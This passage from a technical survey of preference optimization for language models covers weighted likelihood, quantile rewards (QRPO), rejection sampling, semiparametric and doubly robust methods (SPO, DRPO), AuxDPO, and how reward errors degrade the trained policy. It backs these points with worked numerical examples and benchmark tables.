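Too few samples thus move the policy too little. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the resampled policy's KL divergence from the reference is never greater than that of π⋆. They also give an upper bound on the resampled policy's divergence that uses only the shares. The bound is log N minus the entropy of the shares, averaged over batches, and it is always less than π⋆'s divergence plus log 2, or 0.69. In the N = 2 case, the bound is 0.09, the resampled policy's divergence is 0.04 and that of π⋆ is 0.26. The proof needs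 no upper limit on the weights, and a numerical search suggests that the most the bound can exceed π⋆'s divergence is nearer 0.15.

For long text and a small β, the estimate of Z can be hopeless. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a large number n of reference responses, the standard deviation of the estimated β·log Z is about

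β·√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n).

At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about e^100 responses per prompt. They round this to 10^40, though it is closer to 10^43.

The formula holds only when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²), yet Matrenok and colleagues also apply it to n = 10. The error there comes more from bias than from noise. If the average reward is zero, the true value of β·log Z is 5, but the estimate can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, which averages 1.54 for ten draws. Repeated estimates would therefore be fairly close to each other, and all far too low.

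### The effective sample size

Unequal weights also make averages noisier. Suppose some property of the responses has variance s². If we treat the shares as fixed, its weighted average has variance s²·Σvᵢ², while a plain average of n responses has variance s²/n. The two are equal when n is

n_eff = 1/Σvᵢ² = (Σ exp(rᵢ/β))² / Σ exp(rᵢ/β)².

Multiplying each share by N gives weights that average 1. Their mean square is one plus their variance, so n_eff = N/(1 + variance).

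For a batch of ten with five As, four Bs and one C, n_eff is 23.3²/89.2 = 6.1 at β = 1 and 89.2²/3,204 = 2.5 at β = 0.5. These values are a tenth of the 61 and 25 found earlier for 100 draws.

A high n_eff doesn't prove that a batch is good. If the ten draws had been six As and four Bs, n_eff at β = 0.5 would have been 5.6, more than twice as high, even though the batch would have lacked the most important response.

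Capping the weights raises n_eff but changes the target policy. If we cap C's density ratio at 3, down from 6.12, and rescale the weights, 100 draws are equivalent to 40 equally weighted draws instead of 25. The target policy's average reward falls from 1.56 to 1.35.

### Rejection sampling

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used the weights to decide which responses to keep. They accept a candidate from the reference policy with probability

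exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The normaliser cancels. At β = 1, the rule at first accepts C always, B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time, so about 31% of draws survive. At β = 0.5 only 16% do. As β approaches zero, the rule keeps just the highest-reward candidates, which is the common practice of best-of-N selection. The accepted responses follow π⋆ only in the limit of unlimited candidates, because r_max comes from the sample.

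In the experiments, an 11-billion-parameter reward model scored 64 candidates per prompt, and the sampler kept eight. The reward model then labelled pairs of these, and a 770-million-parameter policy was trained on the pairs with the DPO loss. The weights therefore determined only which responses were compared. The β in the loss, 0.05, sets the target policy, and the sampler used a separate β of 0.5.

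The table gives win rates against the datasets' target responses, in percent, with the language model PaLM 2-L as judge.

| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| Reference samples, no rejection | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| Reference samples after rejection | 71.9 | 41.0 |

For dialogue, nearly all of the improvement came from new samples labeled by a much larger model, and the weighting itself added 1.4 points. Human raters saw a bigger effect when choosing the best of three summaries. They picked the one from rejection sampling 48% of the time, the one from DPO 21% and the one from unweighted samples 10%.

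### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z by changing the reward. Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), replaces a response's reward with its quantile q, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The normaliser is then the same known number for every prompt:

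Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

With Z known, a single response is enough for training. The loss is the squared difference between β·log(π/π_ref) and q − β·log Z. A response gains probability if its quantile exceeds β·log Z. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, so only the top 23% of reference responses gain probability. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% do.

Using quantiles also limits the size of the weights. The largest density ratio is about 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1, whereas ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 allow ratios up to 22,000 at the same β. The average squared ratio is about 1/(2β), so at β = 0.1 n_eff is about a fifth of N. The drawback is that the weights no longer depend on the size of reward gaps, so a response that is slightly better than 99% of the others gets the same weight as one that is far better.

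The quantile is estimated from between 1 and 20 reference responses in these experiments. With ten responses, the estimate's standard deviation can reach 0.16, which at β = 0.1 means an error of 1.6 in the log ratio. Squared-error regression averages out this noise if the model sees enough similar examples, because the estimated quantile is right on average. An estimate of log Z is too low on average, so averaging would not remove that bias.

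Ties are a bigger concern. For A, B and C the quantiles are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and at β = 1 the true normaliser is 2.08, while the formula gives 1.72. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, but treat the share of tests that a program passes as continuous. If every reference program for a problem fails every test, a new program that also fails them all has a quantile of 1, so training would raise its probability unless such problems are left out.

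They trained 225 models with each method, starting from Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models. The same reward model supplied QRPO's scores, the pair labels for DPO and SimPO, and the score differences for REBEL, which fits differences in log ratios to differences in reward. Magpie-Air is a dataset of responses from a stronger Llama model. The first four columns show length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, and the last shows the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

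| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and about level with SimPO on Mistral. Its advantage over DPO on LeetCode fits the idea that turning scores into pairs loses information, though the 2.5-point gap isn't large given only three runs each. Matrenok and colleagues also report less bias towards long answers on Magpie-Air. But on UltraFeedback, QRPO's unadjusted win rate with Llama was 65.6%, almost 16 points above the adjusted one, which suggests its answers there were long.

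On Magpie-Air, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so the "quantile" only indicated whether the training response scored at least as well as the reference response. Using more reference responses helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model.

### Weighting segments of behaviour

PAWS, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, weights recorded robot movements. People or a simulated judge compare segments of 64 steps, and a Bradley–Terry model learns an advantage for each step so that the segment totals explain the choices. Many different step values give the same total, so the individual values are unreliable. PAWS therefore gives every step in a segment the same weight, exp(A/β), where A is the segment's total advantage. The normaliser is one constant for the whole dataset and does not affect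 the result.

The experiments used ten simulated manipulation tasks, with β set so that n_eff was 10% of the data. The table shows average success rates in percent. Contrastive preference learning fits the policy directly to comparisons, much as DPO does, and Preference Transformer learns a reward first.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 46.2 | 57.3 |
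| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| Separate weight for each step | 40 | 67 |
| PAWS | 50.8 | 78.3 |

The gain came from applying the learned advantage to whole segments, as in its training. Explicit weights computed separately for each step did no better than fitting the policy directly. The test also suits PAWS, because the simulated judge's preferences came from an expert policy's log probabilities, which correspond to advantages. In addition, the data came from policies that were consistently good or bad throughout a segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect separate step weights to do better when errors are uncorrelated.

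Ten people also provided 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. PAWS succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door, compared with 77% for the best alternative, but its lead at pressing a button was only 1 to 2 percentage points. The best n_eff was 10% with 500 comparisons, but a much larger share worked better with 50, so it may be better to fix the absolute number of effective samples rather than the share.

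### When the model can't match the target

Weighted likelihood minimises KL(π⋆‖π), the forward divergence from the target to the model. Reinforcement learning on the penalised reward minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π⋆). The two have the same solution if the model can represent π⋆. (These divergences measure the fit to the target, and are separate from the penalty that defines it.)

Suppose a model cannot distinguish A from B, so it must give them equal probability. At β = 0.5, π⋆ gives A a probability of 0.056, B 0.332 and C 0.612.

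| Fit | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.612 | 1.42 |
| Reverse KL | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.692 | 1.54 |

The forward fit keeps the combined probability of A and B at its correct value, so A becomes more than three times as likely as it should be. Reverse KL penalises that extra probability more heavily, so the reverse fit moves some of it to C. Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason reinforcement learning tends to beat supervised fine-tuning. The difference can be small, though. In this example, the forward fit scores only 0.007 below the reverse fit on the penalised objective.

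Forward KL has a practical advantage because we can estimate it from stored responses, whereas reverse KL needs new samples from the policy throughout training and a reward for each. QRPO minimizes a squared error instead, and its fit depends on which responses are in the training data.

### Explicit weights or direct ratios?

Kim and colleagues see the need for a reward model and a sampled normaliser as drawbacks, which fitting the ratio directly avoids. DPO can also learn from pairs written by a stronger model, whereas reweighting reference samples can't make a response more likely if it never appears among them. Direct fitting is therefore the natural choice when only human comparisons are available, when β is small, or when the reference policy rarely answers well.

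Explicit weights are more attractive when a program can score responses, as with code, or when sampling takes little compute and β is moderate. Liu and colleagues add that judging two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a separate reward model may make better use of the same comparisons. But their reward models agreed with the human choice only 70–73% of the time, and the exponential magnifies mistakes. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its weight by 148. With explicit weights, we can at least read the most heavily weighted responses before training and remove any that are overrated or cap their weights.

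## What if the preference model, the reference or the policy class is wrong?

The methods so far mostly assume that we know how reward differences turn into choices, that we have the right reference policy, and that the model can represent the best policy. If one of these assumptions is false, more data can bring the estimate closer to a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each case.

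### An unknown link function

Suppose that choices depend on reward differences, but through a link that isn't logistic. Kallus simulates this with the link

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the reward difference and s sets the departure from a logistic curve. At s = 1.5 the curve is nearly flat around zero, so people barely react to small differences but almost always notice large ones. In the running example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, people would prefer B to A 56% of the time, C to B 56% and C to A 94%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two steps of 56% should add up to only 62%, so no rewards match all three frequencies.

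DPO then can't fit every pair exactly. With unlimited pairs drawn from the reference policy, the logistic loss gives a reward gap of 0.38 between A and B and 1.01 between B and C, although the true gaps are equal. Pairs of A and B are five times as common as pairs of B and C, so most of the error falls on the rarer pair. If we rescale these rewards so that the resulting policy has the same KL divergence from the reference as the best policy at β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.276, 0.368 and 0.357, while the best policy gives them 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. The average reward falls only from 1.10 to 1.08, so a wrong link can distort a policy a good deal while reducing its average reward only slightly.

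Kallus avoids choosing a link by rearranging the formula for the best policy. As we saw earlier, the difference between two responses' rewards is then β·t, where

t = h(x,y₁) − h(x,y₀), with h = f′(π⋆/π_ref).

For KL, t is the difference between the log density ratios of the two responses. The probability of choosing y₁ is Ψ(t), where Ψ is an unknown increasing function that absorbs β and the link. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through t. The link model implies this single-index model whenever the best policy has the form above. If the policy class also contains the best policy, some policy in the class gives the correct index t.

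### What the choices can still determine

In the example, people choose B over A exactly as often as C over B. If the same strictly increasing link applies to both pairs, the two reward gaps must be equal, whatever the link is. If the frequencies were 60% and 70%, the second gap would be larger, but we couldn't determine by how much from these three responses alone.

A richer set of comparisons can determine the rewards up to one positive scale factor and a separate shift for each prompt. Suppose two indices, t and m(t), fit the choices equally well. On either index, the step from one response to a second, plus the step from the second to a third, must equal the direct step from the first to the third. If the first two steps are u and v on the first index, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through zero. Kallus proves that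 the result holds if the possible comparisons contain enough such chains.

The shifts don't affect the policy, and a divergence budget removes the need to know the scale. After training, we look for the β at which the average divergence equals the budget κ. This requires prompts but no further human judgements. For KL, if π is the trained policy, the resulting policy is proportional to π_ref^(1−1/β)·π^(1/β). Kallus samples from it approximately by mixing the two models' next-token scores with weights 1−1/β and 1/β, which works well when the trained model stays close to the reference.

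### Profiling, orthogonalising and ranking

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the policy, under the common name semiparametric preference optimization (SPO).

For each candidate policy, Profiled SPO (PSPO) sorts the records by their index t and takes as the link the increasing step function that makes the observed choices most likely. To fit this function, it starts with each label as its own group and merges neighbouring groups whenever the earlier one has the higher average. It then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this converges to the best policy, but gives no convergence rate. Small changes in the policy can reorder the records, so the loss is not smooth, and the practical version therefore alternates between updating the policy and refitting the steps.

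Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) replaces the steps with a smooth regression. It predicts the probability for a record as a weighted average of the labels on other records with a similar index. "Orthogonalised" means that errors in this curve affect the policy only through products of small quantities, so a moderately accurate curve is enough. Because the curve can slope downwards, t and −t fit equally well. The learner therefore checks afterwards whether a high index goes with winning, and reverses the sign if it doesn't.

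Ranking SPO (RSPO) needs no estimate of the link. It compares records in which the response y₁ won with records in which it lost, and maximises the share of these pairs in which the index is higher for the record where y₁ won. Comparing records uses the size of t, whereas checking the predicted winner of each record separately would use only its sign.

That share changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. In practice Kallus uses the loss log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))), where sᵢ is the difference in log density ratios between the preferred and dispreferred responses in record i. This loss brings back the logistic function, and with no restrictions on the index, its solution is the log odds of each choice, as in DPO. The practical version therefore offers only partial protection against a wrong link. Kallus's theorem for RSPO covers the exact ranking objective, not this substitute.

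### From index error to policy error

The three learners estimate an index, but we care about the policy. Kallus measures the error in a candidate h by first choosing the scale factor and the shifts that bring it closest to the true h:

ρ(h)² = the smallest average of (a·h(x,y) − b(x) − h⋆(x,y))² over all a > 0 and all b(x),

with the average taken under the reference policy. In the example, DPO's rewards fit best when multiplied by 1.53, and the remaining error ρ is 0.22.

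When both policies meet the same divergence budget, the theorem bounds the distance between the learned policy and the best policy by C·ρ(h) for some constant C. If ρ is zero, the two policies are identical. The conditions include bounded indices and a budget too small to allow any candidate's reward-maximising policy. The pairs that the reference policy would produce must also appear among the compared pairs often enough for the error on one set to carry over to the other. Every response that the reference can give must have a probability of at least some ε > 0.

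For long text, ε is extremely small, and the theorem doesn't show how large C becomes. The distance also averages differences in probability rather than in density ratios, so, like the error bounds for DDRO and RDRO, it can be tiny even if the policy never gives a good response.

### Tests with simulated choices

Kallus's first experiment used ten possible responses to each prompt, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 comparisons, and was repeated 1,000 times. A small neural network defined the rewards, and the policies had the same architecture, so the class contained the best policy. All the methods did well at s = 0, where the link is logistic. As s rose to 1.5 and the link moved away from logistic, the average reward at a KL budget of 0.2 fell for DPO. It also fell for RSPO, which held up only under small departures. PSPO did less well at s = 0 but stayed roughly level, and OSPO was best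 throughout.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and the same kind of link, without the factor of 4, turned the score differences into choices. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from logistic, and the SPO methods held up better. Their ranking differed from the first experiment, with RSPO the most stable and PSPO and OSPO noisy. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. The experiment used only four repetitions, each with 100 batches of four comparisons, and 64 test prompts.

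Both experiments show that a wrong link function can harm DPO. The choices were simulated, though, so the experiments don't measure how far human choices depart from the logistic model.

The method also assumes that every comparison has the same link. That assumption fails if people judge some topics more carefully than others. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption, under which the noise can vary between comparisons as long as equally good responses win equally often. The choices then show only which response has the higher reward, which isn't enough to recover the policy unless the index has a very simple form.

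### Choices that no reward explains

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model by adding up the log odds around a triangle of responses. For a Bradley–Terry model the sum is zero, because the reward differences cancel. With the link above, the log odds are 0.24 for C over B, 0.24 for B over A and −2.76 for A over C, which sum to −2.28. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn at random. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, and in this example it is 0.62.

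Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows every choice probability, is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the model can represent reward functions and shrinks to zero as a neural network grows, while the second depends on the triangle-curl and doesn't change with the network's size. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, provided that the log odds and the scores are bounded. In the example, DPO's excess loss is 0.014 per comparison however large the network is.

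We can't tell from a positive triangle-curl which remedy to use. Here the curl comes from the link, and Kallus's approach can remove the error. Now suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With an increasing link, all three index differences would have to be positive, but they must add up to zero, so changing the link can't help. Methods for finding the winner distribution remain well defined in this case, but they have a different target.

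Wills and colleagues also connect the excess loss to how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. This rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most √(2 × excess loss), which is 0.17 in the example. The actual shortfall there is zero because DPO still ranks A, B and C correctly. Wills and colleagues warn that even a perfect rate doesn't show that the model's responses have improved, since both responses in a pair may have lost probability.

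### The wrong reference policy

When we don't know which model produced the stored responses, we have to estimate the reference policy. DPO can still learn the reward differences, but it applies them to the reference policy we supply, so an error in our estimate carries over to the learned policy. The error affects methods that use density ratios to compute averages from stored responses more directly, because they need the probabilities with which those responses were drawn.

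Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrow a solution from the statistics of medical treatments. Their target, which doesn't require a reward, is the probability that a response from the policy π beats one from the reference policy. In the running example, this probability is 0.605 for the best policy at β = 1.

We can estimate it from stored comparisons in two obvious ways. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two responses in a record, and let Z be 1 if Y₁ won and 0 otherwise. Let ĝ(y,y′) be a model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y to y′, and let ŵ = π/π̂_ref be the density ratio of π to the estimated reference policy.

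- The direct estimator draws new responses y from π and averages ½[ĝ(y,Y₁) + ĝ(y,Y₂)]. It is right if ĝ is right.
- The importance-sampling estimator averages ½[ŵ(Y₁)·Z + ŵ(Y₂)·(1 − Z)], which is half the density ratio of the winner. It is right if π̂_ref is right.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct one and adds a correction, the average of

½·[ŵ(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₂)]·[Z − ĝ(Y₁,Y₂)].

The second bracket is the preference model's error on an observed choice. If ĝ is correct, this error averages zero for every pair, so the correction also averages zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, weighting the errors on stored responses gives the direct estimator's average error on responses from π, and the correction removes it exactly.

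We can check this with a preference model that always predicts 50% and a reference estimate that gives A, B and C equal probability. The table shows each estimator's average; the true value is 0.605.

| Preference model | Reference estimate | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Always 50% | Right | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
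| Right | Uniform | 0.605 | 0.526 | 0.605 |
| Always 50% | Uniform | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.537 |

If ĝ gives complementary probabilities when we swap the responses, the remaining bias is the average of

[ŵ(Y₁) − w(Y₁)]·[g(Y₁,Y₂) − ĝ(Y₁,Y₂)],

where w and g are the true ratio and preference probability. Two small errors therefore produce a much smaller one. Xu and colleagues also prove that when both estimates converge fast enough, the estimator reaches the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples.

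### Training with the doubly robust estimate

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) maximises this estimate minus β times the KL divergence from π̂_ref. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's average reward falls below the maximum. DRPO's bound contains the product of the errors in the reference policy and the reward. The bound for standard reinforcement learning with a reward model contains only the reward error, and DPO's contains only the reference error.

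A product of two errors is smaller than each of them only if both are below 1. The reference error is the typical size of π̂_ref/π_ref − 1 for a whole response. Over a long response, small errors in each token's probability can compound and push the reference error far above 1, which makes DRPO's bound worse than the one for reinforcement learning. The proofs assume bounded ratios, which rules out such extremes.

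The KL penalty also depends on π̂_ref. For a fixed β, the policy that maximises the ideal objective is π̂_ref multiplied by exp(c/β) and rescaled, where c is a response's chance of beating a reference response. An error in π̂_ref therefore still affects the result, and the double robustness theorem requires β to shrink to zero as the data grow. The experiments used β = 0.04, which would give C a probability of 97% in the running example.

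Xu and colleagues clip the density ratios for whole responses to between 0.04 and 2.5 to limit the variance. Clipping weakens the protection against a bad preference model once the policy has moved away from the reference. In the policy just described, C's ratio is 9.7, so it is clipped to 2.5. If the preference model always predicts 50%, this policy's estimated chance of beating the reference is 0.57 with clipped ratios, but the true chance is 0.78.

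Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the judge so that they knew the true preferences. The wrong preference model gave random probabilities, and the wrong reference was the base model before fine-tuning. The table shows the root-mean-square error with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Ingredients | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
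| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

Getting one ingredient right clearly helps. But when the preference model is wrong, the error levels off at 0.129 instead of going to zero as the theorem implies. Clipping is a likely cause, because the ratios in this test were capped at 100, and a cap introduces a bias that more data doesn't remove.

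DRPO was used to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. The reference policy had been fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data, so it didn't match the source of the compared responses. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, DRPO's summaries beat those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time, including 69.5% against the rejection sampling method of Liu and colleagues. DRPO also did clearly better than both DPO itself and reinforcement learning. The judge's instructions favoured shorter summaries, which may have affected the margins.

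The results for dialogue were closer. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with reinforcement learning and was about level with DPO. With a more general preference model, which allows cyclic preferences, DRPO was the best method on held-out prompts from the same dataset. On the broader AlpacaEval instructions, it was about as good as DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

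These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a wrong reference, because DRPO draws two or three new responses per prompt during training and scores them with a separate preference model, while DPO does neither. Reinforcement learning is a more informative comparison because it also uses new samples and a reward model. But Xu and colleagues found reinforcement learning very sensitive to its settings on the dialogue data, so some of DRPO's advantage there may come from more stable training.

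### A policy class that is too small

A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent the best policy even if the link and the reference are right. We saw earlier that the best available policy under the KL-penalised objective is then the one with the smallest KL(π‖π⋆). DPO finds a different one. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited data it minimises

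Σ n(x,y,y′) · KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities),

where the sum runs over prompts and pairs of responses, and n is the number of times people compared each pair. The counts matter only when the model can't fit every pair, and they then decide which errors it makes.

Their counterexample has three responses whose rewards are, up to a constant, those of A, B and C. The reference policy is now uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

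π(A) ∝ 1, π(B) ∝ exp(θ), π(C) ∝ exp(−θ).

Raising B relative to A therefore always lowers C relative to A. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Matching their choices between A and B requires θ = 1/β, because B is one point better than A. Matching their choices between B and C requires θ = −1/(2β), and matching those between A and C requires θ = −2/β. The table shows the results at β = 1.

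| Comparisons in the data | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Almost all A with B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| Almost all B with C | −0.5 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 1.20 |
| Almost all A with C | −2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 1.75 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 0.314 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 1.17 |
| Best policy in the class | −0.99 | 0.245 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 1.42 |

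If most comparisons are between A and B, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the average reward lower than before training. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes this, because the labels are uncorrupted, the data is unlimited, and the reference gives each response the same probability. If most comparisons are between A and C, DPO achieves a higher average reward than the best policy in the class but also incurs a higher penalty, so its overall score is 1.09, compared with 1.15 for the best policy.

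Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model avoids the first failure. The reference policy is in the class and has a penalty of zero, so the policy with the best penalised score must have at least the reference's average reward. The reward model must be flexible enough to learn the true rewards, and the data must include enough comparisons with C to learn them.

Estimating the link doesn't correct for a policy class that is too small. Kallus notes that choices still depend on a single index in this case, but no policy in the class has the right one. PSPO, OSPO and RSPO may then converge to three different policies, and an index that fits the choices well may still give a poor policy. The theorems for these learners don't cover this case.

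### Adding offsets to the rewards

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response, which lets the model fit choices that the policy alone can't. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

average under the reference policy of δ(x,y)·∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters. Offsets that meet this condition are changes in reward that wouldn't, to a first approximation, move the best policy in the class.

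In the counterexample, the gradient is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so B and C must have the same offset, d. We can set A's offset to zero. The reward differences from A then give βθ + d = 1 for B and −βθ + d = 2 for C, so d = 1.5 and θ = −1/(2β). The model can now fit every pair, so the answer no longer depends on the counts, as long as the data link all three responses.

The first-order approximation is accurate only when β is large and the policy barely moves. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, and the best value is about −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.5, but the best value is −0.99. The theorem for AuxDPO therefore assumes a large β.

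A second gap between theory and practice may matter more. The theory gives every possible response an offset, and responses far outnumber parameters, so many sets of offsets meet the condition. A real dataset has only two offsets per comparison, usually far fewer than the number of parameters. If the gradients for the stored responses are linearly independent, which is likely in a large model, only δ = 0 meets the condition exactly, and AuxDPO is the same as DPO. To avoid this trivial solution, the practical version for large models replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero. These offsets may therefore harm the policy.

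AuxDPO still did well in experiments. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B generated correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on UltraFeedback or on other MMLU-Pro questions. Before this training, the model scored 25.4%. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes the model for lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
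|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Gopalan and colleagues also tested three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, measuring how often each model gave the correct or preferred response a higher probability than the alternative. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO did better than AuxDPO in one.

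If a small policy class causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only some of the layers, or only a small adapter in the last layer, and AuxDPO had a clear advantage in the most restricted settings. But its 12-point lead over DPO in the table, after training on UltraFeedback, came from a model with all its parameters trainable. The offsets may also help in another way, for example by reducing the influence of records that the policy can't fit. A comparison with offsets that ignore the gradient condition would help distinguish these explanations.

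## How does an error in the ratio become a loss of quality?

Estimated rewards always contain some error, which the reweighting formula exponentiates. Under the KL penalty, overrating a response by e multiplies its unnormalised weight by exp(e/β). The loss of quality depends on β and on how often the new policy produces the responses whose rewards are wrong.

### What one wrong reward does

Suppose the learner in the running example overrates C by one point and gets the other rewards right. At β = 1, C's weight grows by a factor of 2.72 and its probability rises from 0.318 to 0.559. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.39 and the probability rises from 0.612 to 0.921. The table also shows the effect of overrating A, the worst response.

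| β | Error | A | B | C | Change in average reward | Loss on the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | – | – |
| 1 | C overrated by 1 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.559 | +0.32 | 0.123 |
| 1 | A overrated by 1 | 0.427 | 0.341 | 0.232 | −0.30 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | – | – |
| 0.5 | C overrated by 1 | 0.011 | 0.067 | 0.921 | +0.35 | 0.125 |
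| 0.5 | A overrated by 1 | 0.305 | 0.244 | 0.451 | −0.41 | 0.152 |

Overrating C raises the average reward because C is the best response, so the error acts much like a smaller β. The penalised objective still falls, because the divergence penalty increases by more than the reward does. Overrating A lowers both the average reward and the penalised objective. Overrating all three responses equally would have no effect.

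### Small errors

Let π̂ be the best policy for the estimated reward r + e. It is π⋆·exp(e/β), rescaled to sum to one. Write t = 1/β, and let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(t·e) under π⋆. The log ratio of π̂ to π⋆ is then t·e − K(t), and the derivative K′(t) is the average of e under π̂. Averaging the log ratio under π̂ gives

KL(π̂‖π⋆) = t·K′(t) − K(t).

When t·e is small, K(t) is approximately t·mean(e) + t²·Var(e)/2, with the mean and variance taken under π⋆. After substitution the means cancel and t²·Var(e)/2 remains. Missing the best policy costs β times this divergence, so

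loss on the penalised objective ≈ Var(e)/(2β).

For the plain average reward, note that π̂ is approximately π⋆·[1 + (e − mean(e))/β]. Averaging r under this policy gives

change in average reward ≈ Cov(r, e)/β.

Because π⋆ maximises the objective, small moves away from it have no first-order effect on the objective, and the loss is quadratic in the error. The average reward is not at its maximum at π⋆, so it changes in proportion to the error. If the learner overrates A by 0.1 at β = 1, the average reward falls by 0.024 and the objective by 0.0009. An error of 0.2 roughly doubles the fall in reward, to 0.050, and quadruples the loss on the objective, to 0.0036.

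These approximations fail once the error is comparable to β. If C is overrated by 1 at β = 0.5, the formula predicts a loss of 0.237, but the true loss is 0.125, because C's probability can't rise above one. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the approximations fail once the error reaches about 0.1.

### Errors that the data hide

The variance in the formula is an average under π⋆, but the learner fits its rewards to the responses in the dataset. We assume that the reference policy produced these responses, and write ε for the root-mean-square error of the rewards under the reference. When the learner overrates C by 1, ε² is 0.1, because C makes up a tenth of the reference's responses. The policy trained on these rewards at β = 0.5 gives C 92% of the time, so the mean squared error of the rewards under that policy is 0.92.

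The average density ratio that Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage, called the coverage coefficient, connects the two errors:

Γ(π) = average of w under π = average of w² under π_ref.

The reference itself has Γ = 1, and Γ grows as a policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives. The transfer bound then takes one line:

average of |e| under π = average of w·|e| under π_ref ≤ √Γ(π) · ε.

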